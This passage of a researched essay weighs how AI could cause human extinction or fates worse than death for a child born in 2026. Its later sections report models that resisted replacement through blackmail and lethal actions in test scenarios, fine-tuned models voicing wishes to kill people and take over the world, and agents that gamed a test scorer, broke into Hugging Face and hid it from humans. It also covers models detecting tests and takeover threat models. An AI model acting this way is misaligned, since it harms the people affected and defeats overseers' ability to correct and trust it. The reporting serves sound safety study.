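Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every transition needs its own evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence that AI activity can become hazardous, but hardly any evidence that such agents could shut down a continent's electricity. Even if they did, a great many people there would still be alive.

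Hospitals, food distribution and emergency services depend on electricity and communications, which also depend on each other. Researchers have found in computer models of linked networks that a failure in one can spread to the others and do more damage than it would in a single network. Applying this to the real world would require showing that real connections resemble the modeled ones and that backup generators, spare suppliers and emergency procedures would fail as well. A case for extinction would also have to explain how people who never depended on these networks would die.

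Evidence about recovery from local disasters is just as hard to apply to a worldwide one. After a storm, a city usually gets its power back because repair crews, fuel and spare parts arrive from elsewhere. In a worldwide disaster there would be nowhere else for them to come from, so even many local recoveries are weak evidence about a global one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore suggest measuring narrower things, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they can then stop it.

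A long list of steps can make extinction look less likely than it is, a criticism Lifland made of Carlsmith's report. Some catastrophes might skip steps, and protections that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge both points and don't estimate a probability. Their analysis is most useful for finding what evidence a particular argument lacks. The biggest gap is usually near the end, in showing that a terrible catastrophe would go on to kill everyone.

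### If people have already lost control

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that existing AI systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would first have to get much better at skills such as long-term planning and resisting attempts to shut it down.

That conclusion is less secure now than when they wrote it. At the time, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and agents can now complete longer ones. They also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a company could release a dangerous model without discovering the danger.

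Taking control doesn't require the ability to kill everyone. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such risks, argues that RAND got this wrong. People who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million people. Once an AI was in control, the Observatory says, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

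The Dutch example shows that conquest can take far less effort than extermination. It doesn't show that extermination follows conquest, since nearly all of those nine million people outlived the occupation. But an AI that had already taken over would face only two of RAND's four conditions, because it would control the important physical systems and would no longer need to hide. It would still have to be able to run without people, and it would have to want them dead or not care whether they died.

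The Observatory's reply is weaker on timing. One of its defenders says in the comments that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans after a takeover. That may be true, but a plan that takes even two hundred years would not threaten the life of a child born in December 2026.

### Slow routes

Even without an attack, people could lose what they need to live. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a critical event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She sees no inherent reason to think this is less likely than a single decisive catastrophe, but says the hypothesis needs more support.

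A more specific version begins with an economy run by machines. People are no longer needed as workers, and more and more of the land, water and energy goes to what the machines produce. At first owners and governments can reverse this. Later they may still have the legal right to switch the machines off, but no other way to grow food or run hospitals. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this kind of dependence as a reason people may not use an off switch even when it works. If the machines' needs then conflicted with ours, people could run out of food or habitable places, even though nobody had decided to kill them.

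None of these writers says how long this would take, but a rough calculation gives an idea. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. That is tiny compared with the heat from the sun. A thousand times as much would warm the planet about ten times as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and would leave little of it habitable. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so if energy use grows in step with the machine economy:

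time needed ≈ 10 × doubling time

The table starts from the two dates in the AI Impacts survey.

| Machine economy doubles every | Time needed | Starting in 2042 | Starting in 2098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 250 years | 2292 | 2348 |
| 10 years | 100 years | 2142 | 2198 |
| 5 years | 50 years | 2092 | 2148 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 2052 | 2108 |

The world economy now doubles roughly every 25 years. At that pace, the planet would not become too hot until long after the child and her grandchildren had died. She could otherwise expect to live until sometime between 2111 and 2117. For the planet to become too hot in her lifetime, a machine economy would have to double about every seven years if it started in 2042, or in less than two years if it started in 2098. Factories that build more factories without waiting for people might grow that fast, but nobody has seen it happen.

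The calculation is crude. Solar panels would add much less heat than nuclear or fusion power, because most of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would compete with farms for land. Hunger could therefore kill people well before heat did. But in the slower cases, people would have decades of warning and might act on it.

A slow decline in births couldn't cause extinction within the lifetime of a child born today. Even if nobody had a baby after 2042, the youngest people would be only about 75 when she reached the end of an average life, and the last of them would probably live into the 2140s or later. She might be lonely in old age, with too few workers to care for her.

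So a slow route could kill her only if "slow" meant decades.

### Would today's obstacles stop a superintelligence?

RAND's critics object most strongly to the idea that anyone can list what a superintelligence might do. The Observatory points out that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate. People trying to list every way to destroy a city in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons, because they didn't know the physics.

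*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes this argument more formal using a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In this version, pursuing practically any goal to the extreme ends in human extinction, because it would disrupt the bodies and environment that humans depend on. Restricting the goal may not help. We don't fully understand fundamental physics or all the consequences of the laws we do know, so an AI could get around the restrictions in ways we hadn't foreseen.

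The paper limits the hypothesis to arbitrarily powerful pursuit of a goal. The hypothesis doesn't predict that extinction will happen or specify how powerful an AI would have to be to cause it. It could be true even if no AI built before 2117 came anywhere near the necessary power.

A commenter on the Observatory's article complains that it gives no concrete example, and that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools. A believer in the danger might answer that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. But even a grandmaster can't checkmate with only a king. The dispute is about whether an AI would have the means to kill every human, which greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee, since some obstacles are physical.

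Nobody has described a sure way for AI to kill everyone. We would expect this if no such way existed, but also if one existed that only a superintelligence could find. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The lack of a known method is therefore weak evidence for safety, and it can't support the conclusion that an unknown method exists.

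Anyone who thinks an unknown method probably exists is relying on a general belief about how much technology remains to be discovered. That belief isn't absurd, given how much people have discovered since 1900. It is a good reason not to treat RAND's list as complete, but it comes nowhere near justifying 90% confidence in extinction.

The dispute also matters much more before a takeover than after one. The obstacles RAND describes mostly apply to a secret attack on a world that people still run, and an AI might need a method nobody has thought of to overcome them. An AI that already ran the farms and power stations wouldn't need a new method. Most people would die if it stopped supplying them and kept the land for itself. A few thousand people fishing off a remote island might be unaffected for some time, and their survival would depend on whether the AI ever had a use for the island.

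## Outcomes that could be worse than extinction

If an AI that ran the world left some people alive, on a remote island or in its own cities, the outcome could be worse than extinction for them, and they might come to wish it had killed them. An outcome can also be worse than extinction for the world as a whole, even if no humans are alive.

### Worse for a person, or worse for the world

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) sort bad outcomes by severity and by how many people they affect. They adapted the scheme from Bostrom, who included a "hellish" level of severity but listed no outcomes under it.

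| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |
| Everyone | A thinner ozone layer | Extinction | A global hellscape |

Many people already consider some conditions worse than death. In one study that Sotala and Gloor cite, most hospital patients with severe illnesses said that being unable to get out of bed or needing a feeding tube to live would be worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, and people may misjudge how bad a misfortune would be. People who choose voluntary euthanasia where it is legal provide stronger evidence.

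An outcome can be worse than extinction for a person without being worse for the world, or the reverse. A prisoner who is tortured for decades in an otherwise happy country suffers a fate worse than death, but the world he lives in is still far better than an empty one. If an AI quickly killed all humans and filled its data centres with digital minds (minds that run on computers) that suffered terribly, the world would be worse than if humans had merely gone extinct. But a child born in December 2026 would be no worse off, because she would die either way.

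S-risks are risks of suffering on an unprecedented scale, counted across the world as a whole. They are possible mainly because the future could contain so many minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ of them. If one in a billion of these were in agony, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people alive now, even if all the others were happy.

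An s-risk has to involve vastly more suffering than has occurred in all of history. More than 100 billion people have already lived, many of them in misery, so a world in which all eight billion people were miserable might not qualify. According to Rozas's *Review of the book*, the researcher Tobias Baumann makes the related point in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) that not every dystopia is an s-risk. A parent has good reason to worry about ordinary dystopias too. AI could make the child's own life worse than death only if the suffering happened during her lifetime, living people were among the victims, and something kept them alive.

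### AI that wants people to suffer

A spiteful agent will pay a price to make someone else worse off. One simple way to write this is:

value to the AI = what it gets − s × what others get

If s is zero, the AI is indifferent to others. If s is 0.1, it will give up one unit of whatever it wants in order to deprive others of more than ten units of what they want.

In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni suggests that training could produce spite in AIs much as evolution did in people. If AIs train by competing with one another and only their ranking counts, hurting a rival works as well as improving oneself. A reputation for revenge can also be useful, because others hesitate to cross anyone who has it. An AI could also learn vengefulness by imitating human writing, and DiGiovanni cites Bing's chatbot as an example. But a vengeful chat reply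 is very different from a stable wish to hurt people, and so are the malicious answers that experimenters have drawn from later models.

A spiteful competitor harms others to get ahead of them, so an AI that had already defeated everyone would no longer have that reason to harm people. To keep them alive and in pain, it would have to value their suffering for its own sake or believe that they deserved it.

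This is the only route that requires the AI to have been malevolent all along. It could affect the child if such an AI took control during her lifetime. Her suffering might then last well beyond 2117, because an AI with advanced medicine could keep her alive.

### Threats

A kidnapper who wants a ransom needn't dislike the hostage, and an AI could likewise threaten to hurt people without wanting to. Suppose that the target gives in with probability p, that the threatener gains G if it does, and that carrying out the threat costs the threatener C. Making the threat then pays if

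p × G > (1 − p) × C

If targets give in 90% of the time, the threat is worth making even if carrying it out would harm the threatener almost nine times as much as success would benefit it. But one target in ten refuses, and a threatener that wants others to believe its next threat then has a reason to carry out this one.

DiGiovanni thinks the well-known causes of war between rational people could also apply to very intelligent AIs, though he agrees that they would have an incentive to make a deal instead, since it would leave both sides better off. Strikes, for example, cost both the company and its workers money, but they still happen, partly because neither side knows how long the other can hold out. Each side may also doubt that the other would keep an agreement.

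A threat to hurt someone works only on those who care about the victim. If an AI were threatening a human government, the victims would probably be people. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI threatening another AI that cared about suffering might create large numbers of digital minds and torment them. The second AI's compassion would then give the first a reason to cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against making the reduction of suffering an AI's simple backup goal in a world with several superintelligences.

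A threat could affect the child during a struggle for control, or later if several AIs shared the world and at least one cared about people. The danger would be much smaller under a single AI in full control, because it would have nobody left on Earth to threaten.

### A near miss

Most mistakes in an AI's goals would have nothing to do with suffering. An AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible might kill everyone, but it would gain nothing by making them suffer. The closer an AI's goals are to human values, the more they concern how people live, so a remaining error could affect people's lives more. DiGiovanni calls such an error a near miss.

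The crudest near miss is a reversed sign, a small change that could make an AI built to maximize a formula for everything people value minimize it instead. OpenAI made a harmless mistake of this sort with an early language model. It meant to train the model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce the text they rated worst. A powerful AI with the same fault would be malevolent without anyone having intended it.

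Sotala and Gloor describe Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal wouldn't point it towards anything worse than death. If an AI built to make paper clips had its goal reversed, for example, it would only try to get rid of paper clips.

A reversed sign should be easy to notice in a weak model, because the model would behave appallingly from the start, but a value with slightly too much or too little weight is much harder to detect. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth objected that it might give women "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from them might have enforced that priority permanently. Similarly, an AI that valued human life but gave too little weight to suffering might refuse to let anyone die, even people who begged to.

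One outcome worse than extinction could occur only if developers came close to giving an AI the right goals, nobody noticed the remaining flaw, and the AI gained power that nobody could take back. It could easily affect a child born today, since an AI with nearly the right goals would probably keep people alive.

Researchers disagree about how alignment research, the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend, affects the risk of vast suffering. Sotala and Gloor expect it to reduce the risk, because hardly anyone wants such suffering. DiGiovanni thinks that a small improvement in alignment could make a near miss more likely, and that alignment could also help cruel people control a powerful AI. Both views could be right if the research usually helps but sometimes backfires.

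### Cruel rulers

Malice could also come from the person giving the orders. Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits played a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* gives Hitler and Stalin as plausible examples. DiGiovanni adds that people with these traits tend to be skilled manipulators, so those who enjoy cruelty may be unusually eager to gain power and good at getting it.

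Until now, dictators have needed soldiers, police and officials, who can disobey or change sides. Obedient AI could do those jobs, which would let a much smaller group seize power and keep it.

AI might also remove the limit that death has always placed on a tyrant's rule. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Althaus and Baumann worry about malevolent people with access to technologies such as whole brain emulation, which would copy a person's mind into a computer. A ruler copied this way might never die, and one who died could leave an AI to enforce his wishes. DiGiovanni mentions lasting totalitarianism, which the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about in 2008, as a long-term danger in its own right.

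A regime can last for a person's whole life without being permanent. Someone born in North Korea when the state was founded in 1948 is now 78 and has always lived under the rule of one family, which has kept power without advanced AI.

Even AI that isn't misaligned could lead to an outcome worse than extinction if it obeyed a cruel ruler whom no rival could remove. Of all the routes to such an outcome, this is probably the one most likely to make the life of a child born today worse than death, because its victims are living people and it may not need superintelligence. But most people who live under dictators still want to live. The worst treatment would probably fall on those the ruler singled out, such as prisoners, minorities and political opponents.

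The ruler might even have public support, because many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. Sotala and Gloor imagine a society that uses advanced technology to keep criminals alive indefinitely so that it can go on punishing them.

### Suffering as a by-product

An AI's projects could cause suffering as a side effect, as factory farming does. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, and the industry grew because it produced cheap food.

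Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might build robots or software workers that feel pain, because pain is an effective way of steering behaviour, which is presumably why animals evolved it. They say the AI might also give these workers little pleasure. According to one theory, joy is useful mainly because it leads individuals to play, make friends and build skills of their own, and an AI that wanted obedient workers might not value that.

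The other way is through simulations. To learn about human psychology, an AI might simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in various situations, and then delete them. It could also simulate the evolution of life, including hundreds of millions of years of animals eating one another.

Either would be an s-risk only if software can suffer, which philosophers and scientists dispute. The simpler the programs that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create huge numbers of them without trying. Even a well-meaning AI could cause such suffering. One that cared only about humans could ignore the suffering of its own software. One that wanted to fill the universe with happy people might use suffering robots to settle space sooner, since Bostrom has estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost with each second of delay.

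A reader commenting on Baumann's book announcement thought by-product suffering was the most probable kind of s-risk and digital minds its most likely victims. If that is right, the most probable s-risk is also one of the least likely to hurt the child, because even if an AI simulated her, she wouldn't feel what the simulation felt.

### Survival without power

Permanent disempowerment needn't be miserable. If an AI looked after people well, a child born today might live more comfortably than most people do now, and few would think she would be better off dead.

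It is harder to explain why an AI would keep people alive in misery. They might be useful to it, or to an economy nobody controls. Bostrom imagines a world of human minds copied into computers, most of them working constantly. He points out that happy minds may not be the most productive, and that anxious ones might outcompete them. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that this is true only if what is good for business is also good for the workers. This scenario would have little to do with a child born today, since flesh-and-blood people would compete poorly in that economy.

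Neglect is a more likely cause of lasting misery. A machine economy could take most of the land and energy, but people's misery would last only if what remained was just enough to keep them alive.

Poverty alone might not make disempowered people's lives worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of people in the slums of Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son, who was about to get a job at a bakery. But the study mostly measured life satisfaction, not how much people suffered. In other research, day-to-day feelings were more closely connected with autonomy, respect and having someone to count on in an emergency. Disempowered people would have little autonomy and perhaps little respect, but they might still have people to count on.

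An AI could disempower people without malice. If AI took over during the child's lifetime and she survived, she would very probably be disempowered in some way.

### The few estimates that exist

Hardly anyone has quantified these risks. The surveys described earlier covered extinction, disempowerment, deaths and financial losses, but their results include no separate figure for fates worse than death.

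Rozas reports that Baumann thinks the probability of an s-risk can't reasonably be put below one in a thousand. This figure is a judgement rather than a calculated result. It isn't limited to any time period, and it includes s-risks that are unrelated to AI or have non-human victims. DiGiovanni gives no number but says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. That carries some weight because he wants more people to work on s-risks, and a higher probability would have helped his case.

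To turn a figure like Baumann's into a risk for one child, one would need at least two more numbers:

her risk ≤ P(s-risk) × P(in her lifetime | s-risk) × P(living people among the victims | s-risk in her lifetime)

If the last two were a half and a tenth, Baumann's minimum of one in a thousand would give her a risk of at most one in 20,000. Those two fractions are only illustrations, and nobody has evidence for better ones. The total risk that AI makes her life worse than death could be higher, because this result leaves out cruelty on too small a scale to count as an s-risk, such as a merciless dictatorship in one country.

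The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that nobody can calculate a precise probability of vast suffering but argues that it is too high to ignore. Its main reason is that such suffering could come about in many independent ways, all of which must be avoided. This is true, but it makes the total probability significant only if the individual probabilities aren't tiny. Ten independent routes with a probability of one in a thousand each give a total of about one in 100, while ten at one in a million each give about one in 100,000.

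The Center, which Baumann co-founded, also points out that the causes are familiar. People have inflicted suffering on purpose, tolerated it for profit and left wild animals to endure it. This is good evidence that such motives can produce great suffering, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do, since an AI might not share them.

### Few goals require anyone to suffer

The strongest reason to think such outcomes unlikely is that they require such specific conditions. For the child to suffer for decades under AI, it would have to keep her alive, conscious and in distress, which takes food, space and attention. An AI with no interest in people might kill them while pursuing something else, but it would have no reason to keep them alive to suffer.

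People don't generally want suffering either. Bostrom has argued that a civilisation advanced enough to settle space could probably give everyone a life worth living. Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor also discuss, describes people as "not evil, just lazy". He argues that they put up with factory farming because it is efficient, and would give it up if growing meat from cells became cheaper, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. He admits that the same desire for efficiency could cause suffering in other circumstances.

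Carl Shulman makes a more mathematical argument. Suppose that future civilisations build some computers to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy and others to produce as much suffering as possible. If equal amounts of pleasure and suffering take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would lead to more pleasure than suffering. But this argument concerns only the balance between the two, so there could still be an enormous amount of suffering, and the victims would get nothing from the pleasure elsewhere.

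Sotala and Gloor reply that having the means to prevent suffering doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. When they wrote, about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of the world's food went to waste. Better ships made it possible to carry close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Neither the hunger nor the slave trade required anyone to want suffering for its own sake.

Threats and near misses are a more direct answer to the claim that few goals involve suffering. A threat can make suffering useful to an AI that doesn't otherwise care about it. Developers also try to make AI care about people rather than picking its goals at random, so even their failures may leave it with goals that concern people.

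That answer is right, but each of these routes needs further conditions. A threat leads to suffering only if rival powers exist, one of them cares about the victims, and bargaining fails. A near miss requires developers to come very close to solving a hard problem and then fail in one of the few ways that leave people alive but suffering. An AI can be indifferent to people without any of these conditions. So if a misaligned AI takes over, the child seems considerably more likely to die, or to live in tolerable conditions, than to be kept in torment.

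Some people who work on s-risks don't think a low probability is reason enough to dismiss them. They multiply a catastrophe's probability by its number of victims, so one that could involve 10¹⁶ victims can be the world's most important problem even at odds of one in a billion. Rozas points out that, by this reasoning, a large enough catastrophe would outweigh everything else however small its probability, a conclusion most people find very hard to accept. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that s-risks aren't improbable enough for this to be a concern.

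The problem is less serious for a parent, because only one child's life is at stake. It would become serious again if an AI could keep the child alive and suffering for thousands of years.

### Why people rank these outcomes differently

Suppose people had to choose between extinction and a future with nine billion happy people and one billion in torment. Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. If each happy life counts as +1 and each tormented life as −1, that future is worth +8 billion and extinction is worth zero, so classical utilitarians would choose that future.

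Supporters of suffering-focused ethics give suffering more weight. If it counts w times as much as happiness, the value of the same future in billions is

9 − w

and extinction is better whenever w is greater than 9. Some people go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Sotala and Gloor find this intuition in Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. Others, including some Buddhists and followers of Epicurus, regard happiness as nothing more than the absence of suffering. For them, nine billion happy people have nothing that an empty world lacks.

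Another view is that we should make people happy but have no reason to create new people just because they would be happy. Nobody misses out by never being born, though people born into misery do suffer. On this view, the loss of future generations matters much less, but killing people is still wrong because they have lives to lose. A person could therefore think that humanity dying out peacefully would be no tragedy and still regard the killing of a seven-year-old as a terrible wrong.

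*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes some more pessimistic positions. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, because of the suffering lives contain. Todd May argues that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, since people torment so many animals and will probably continue to.

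At the other extreme, some philosophers think that humanity is worth preserving in itself, as a language or an old forest might be. Someone with this view could prefer almost any survival to extinction. But if an AI had altered people until they had little in common with us, a person who values humanity as it is might not count that as survival.

Another reason to prefer survival is that humanity might recover, discover that its values were mistaken and do better. The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, though Mogensen observes that this is far from saying they will. DiGiovanni objects that in the futures with the most suffering, people have typically lost control, so they couldn't act on whatever they learned. Survival under an AI offers hope only if people have some chance of regaining control or the AI has some chance of changing.

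Even the definition of an s-risk can affect the ranking. Rozas imagines a universe full of people whose lives are wonderful except for a few minutes of mild discomfort. With enough people, the discomfort would add up to more than all the suffering in history. This would be a very serious s-risk by Baumann's definition, which counts total suffering, but hardly anyone would prefer extinction to it. Sotala and Gloor avoid the problem by requiring the suffering to be severe.

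They also distinguish a future that is bad at some point from one that is bad overall. A classical utilitarian, who counts the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, could accept a century of misery if a million good years followed. But a child who lived her whole life in that century would not benefit from the good years.

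## What experiments and incidents show about hostile behaviour

So far, people have relied on argument and estimates to judge what an AI might want, but they can also watch what existing models do. An AI could harm people because it helps with a task or because it wants them harmed. By late 2026, AI agents had broken into a real company while trying to pass a test. Researchers had seen something like malice mostly in models they had trained on bad examples themselves.

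### Models that turned malicious

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with programming, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated things, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world.

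In some answers, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the model also expressed willingness to kill people and a goal of taking over the world. Nothing like this appeared in the training examples, so Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

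Schreiber and Goldstein report that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate.

Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither produced the effect. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant quietly harming the person it was supposed to help.

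Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then found a likely cause, which they reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. This made it more misaligned than insecure code had, while correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money fast, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

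The OpenAI team compared activity inside the model before and after the training. One pattern had become much stronger, and in ordinary text it was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" in an unmodified GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the malice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from human writing, including villains. They suggest that training on bad advice makes the model imitate villains more, because villains are likely to give such advice, and that it then picks up the rest of their behaviour too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns in open models to web pages about villains and domination.

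So the malice seems to come from a character that the model has learned to imitate rather than from a grievance or a plan. The model would still be dangerous if it controlled something important, because a good enough imitation of a villain does what a villain would do. But the experiments mostly measured answers to questions. Writing that you want to rule the world is much easier than working towards it for months, and the experiments don't show that such a model would do the latter.

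### Whether the malice can be removed

OpenAI found the effect easy to reverse. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a smaller model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The model seemed to recover after 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again.

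Prevention may be more reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two consistently became misaligned. The misalignment appeared late in training, so the researchers could avoid it by stopping early, when the models had learned an average of 93% of the task.

Both of the consistently misaligned models had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and larger models tended to be affected more. If that pattern continues, the problem will get worse as models get larger. But small models can be affected too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with seven billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice, compared with less than 5% before. Percentages from different experiments aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the questions, the judge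 and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

A low rate may also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions harmlessly. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than just bored, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers got a larger effect by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations:

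| Share of insecure code in the training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |

Training on the good examples afterwards also left some misalignment that coding cues could bring out, even with 10,000 examples. A model can therefore pass the standard tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble the bad part of its training, and its developers may not know about that part.

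### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models that nobody had trained to misbehave would harm people to protect themselves or their goals. It gave Claude Opus 4 fictional emails revealing that an engineer was having an affair, and told the model that it was about to be replaced. The model tried several times to blackmail the engineer, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

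A month later Anthropic published a larger study of what it called agentic misalignment, testing 16 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The Decoder reports that each model worked as an email agent in a simulated company and could send messages without human review. In one version, a manager with a secret affair was about to shut the model down, and Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs.

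Anthropic also tested the models in a lethal scenario. According to Fortune (2025), most of them took actions that led to the death of a fictional company executive when the executive planned to replace them and had aims that conflicted with their goal.

*Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, an online discussion, quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the study's researchers, as saying that he went through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude and was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model. He also found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals alone was enough to trigger it.

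Someone who tries hundreds of prompts will probably find one that leads a model to blackmail, so we can't infer from the 96% how often Claude would blackmail anybody in ordinary use. The results for other companies' models are harder to dismiss, because Lynch had adjusted the prompts to Claude and hadn't selected them for their effect on those models.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the set-up was unrealistic. If a story contains a threat, a secret and an email account, blackmail is the obvious next scene, and a model trained to continue text may simply write it. thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, relays Hubinger's reply that Anthropic wouldn't want Claude to blackmail people even in an unrealistic scenario. thezvi adds that the main problem with such scenarios is instead that a model might recognise the test and behave well because of it.

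*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, raises the same problem, which makes newer models' results hard to interpret. A low blackmail rate in a 2026 model could mean that it has better goals or that it is better at spotting the test. The behaviour of 2026 models when nobody was trying to provoke them is more informative.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

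In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of how well its models could attack software. It gave each of tens of thousands of agents a program to break into, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the permitted way. Many of the agents given one of these tasks began looking for a way to cheat.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and in five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got into its internal systems and copied private data.

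Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, who made the estimates of deaths after a takeover, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Stealing answers seemed to matter less. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time identified learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. It listed seven kinds of motive, none of them a wish to hurt Hugging Face or its users. The agents were also wrong about how the scorer worked, and were trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

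Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts only rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. During the break-in, another wanted to email a researcher to request access to some data, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system.

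None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gain information for the others, and many helped one another with no benefit to themselves. This loyalty to the group made the attack larger.

OpenAI had already had a warning. Wijk and colleagues report that in late June agents gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, where they were also leaving messages for one another. OpenAI says it then paused some tests, fixed the flaw and erased the messages. It restarted testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

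The findings are less certain than they sound. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They caught Sol making mistakes and can't rule out that it lied. About 5% of the agents involved were themselves copies of Sol, and the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions.

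### Deception on the open internet

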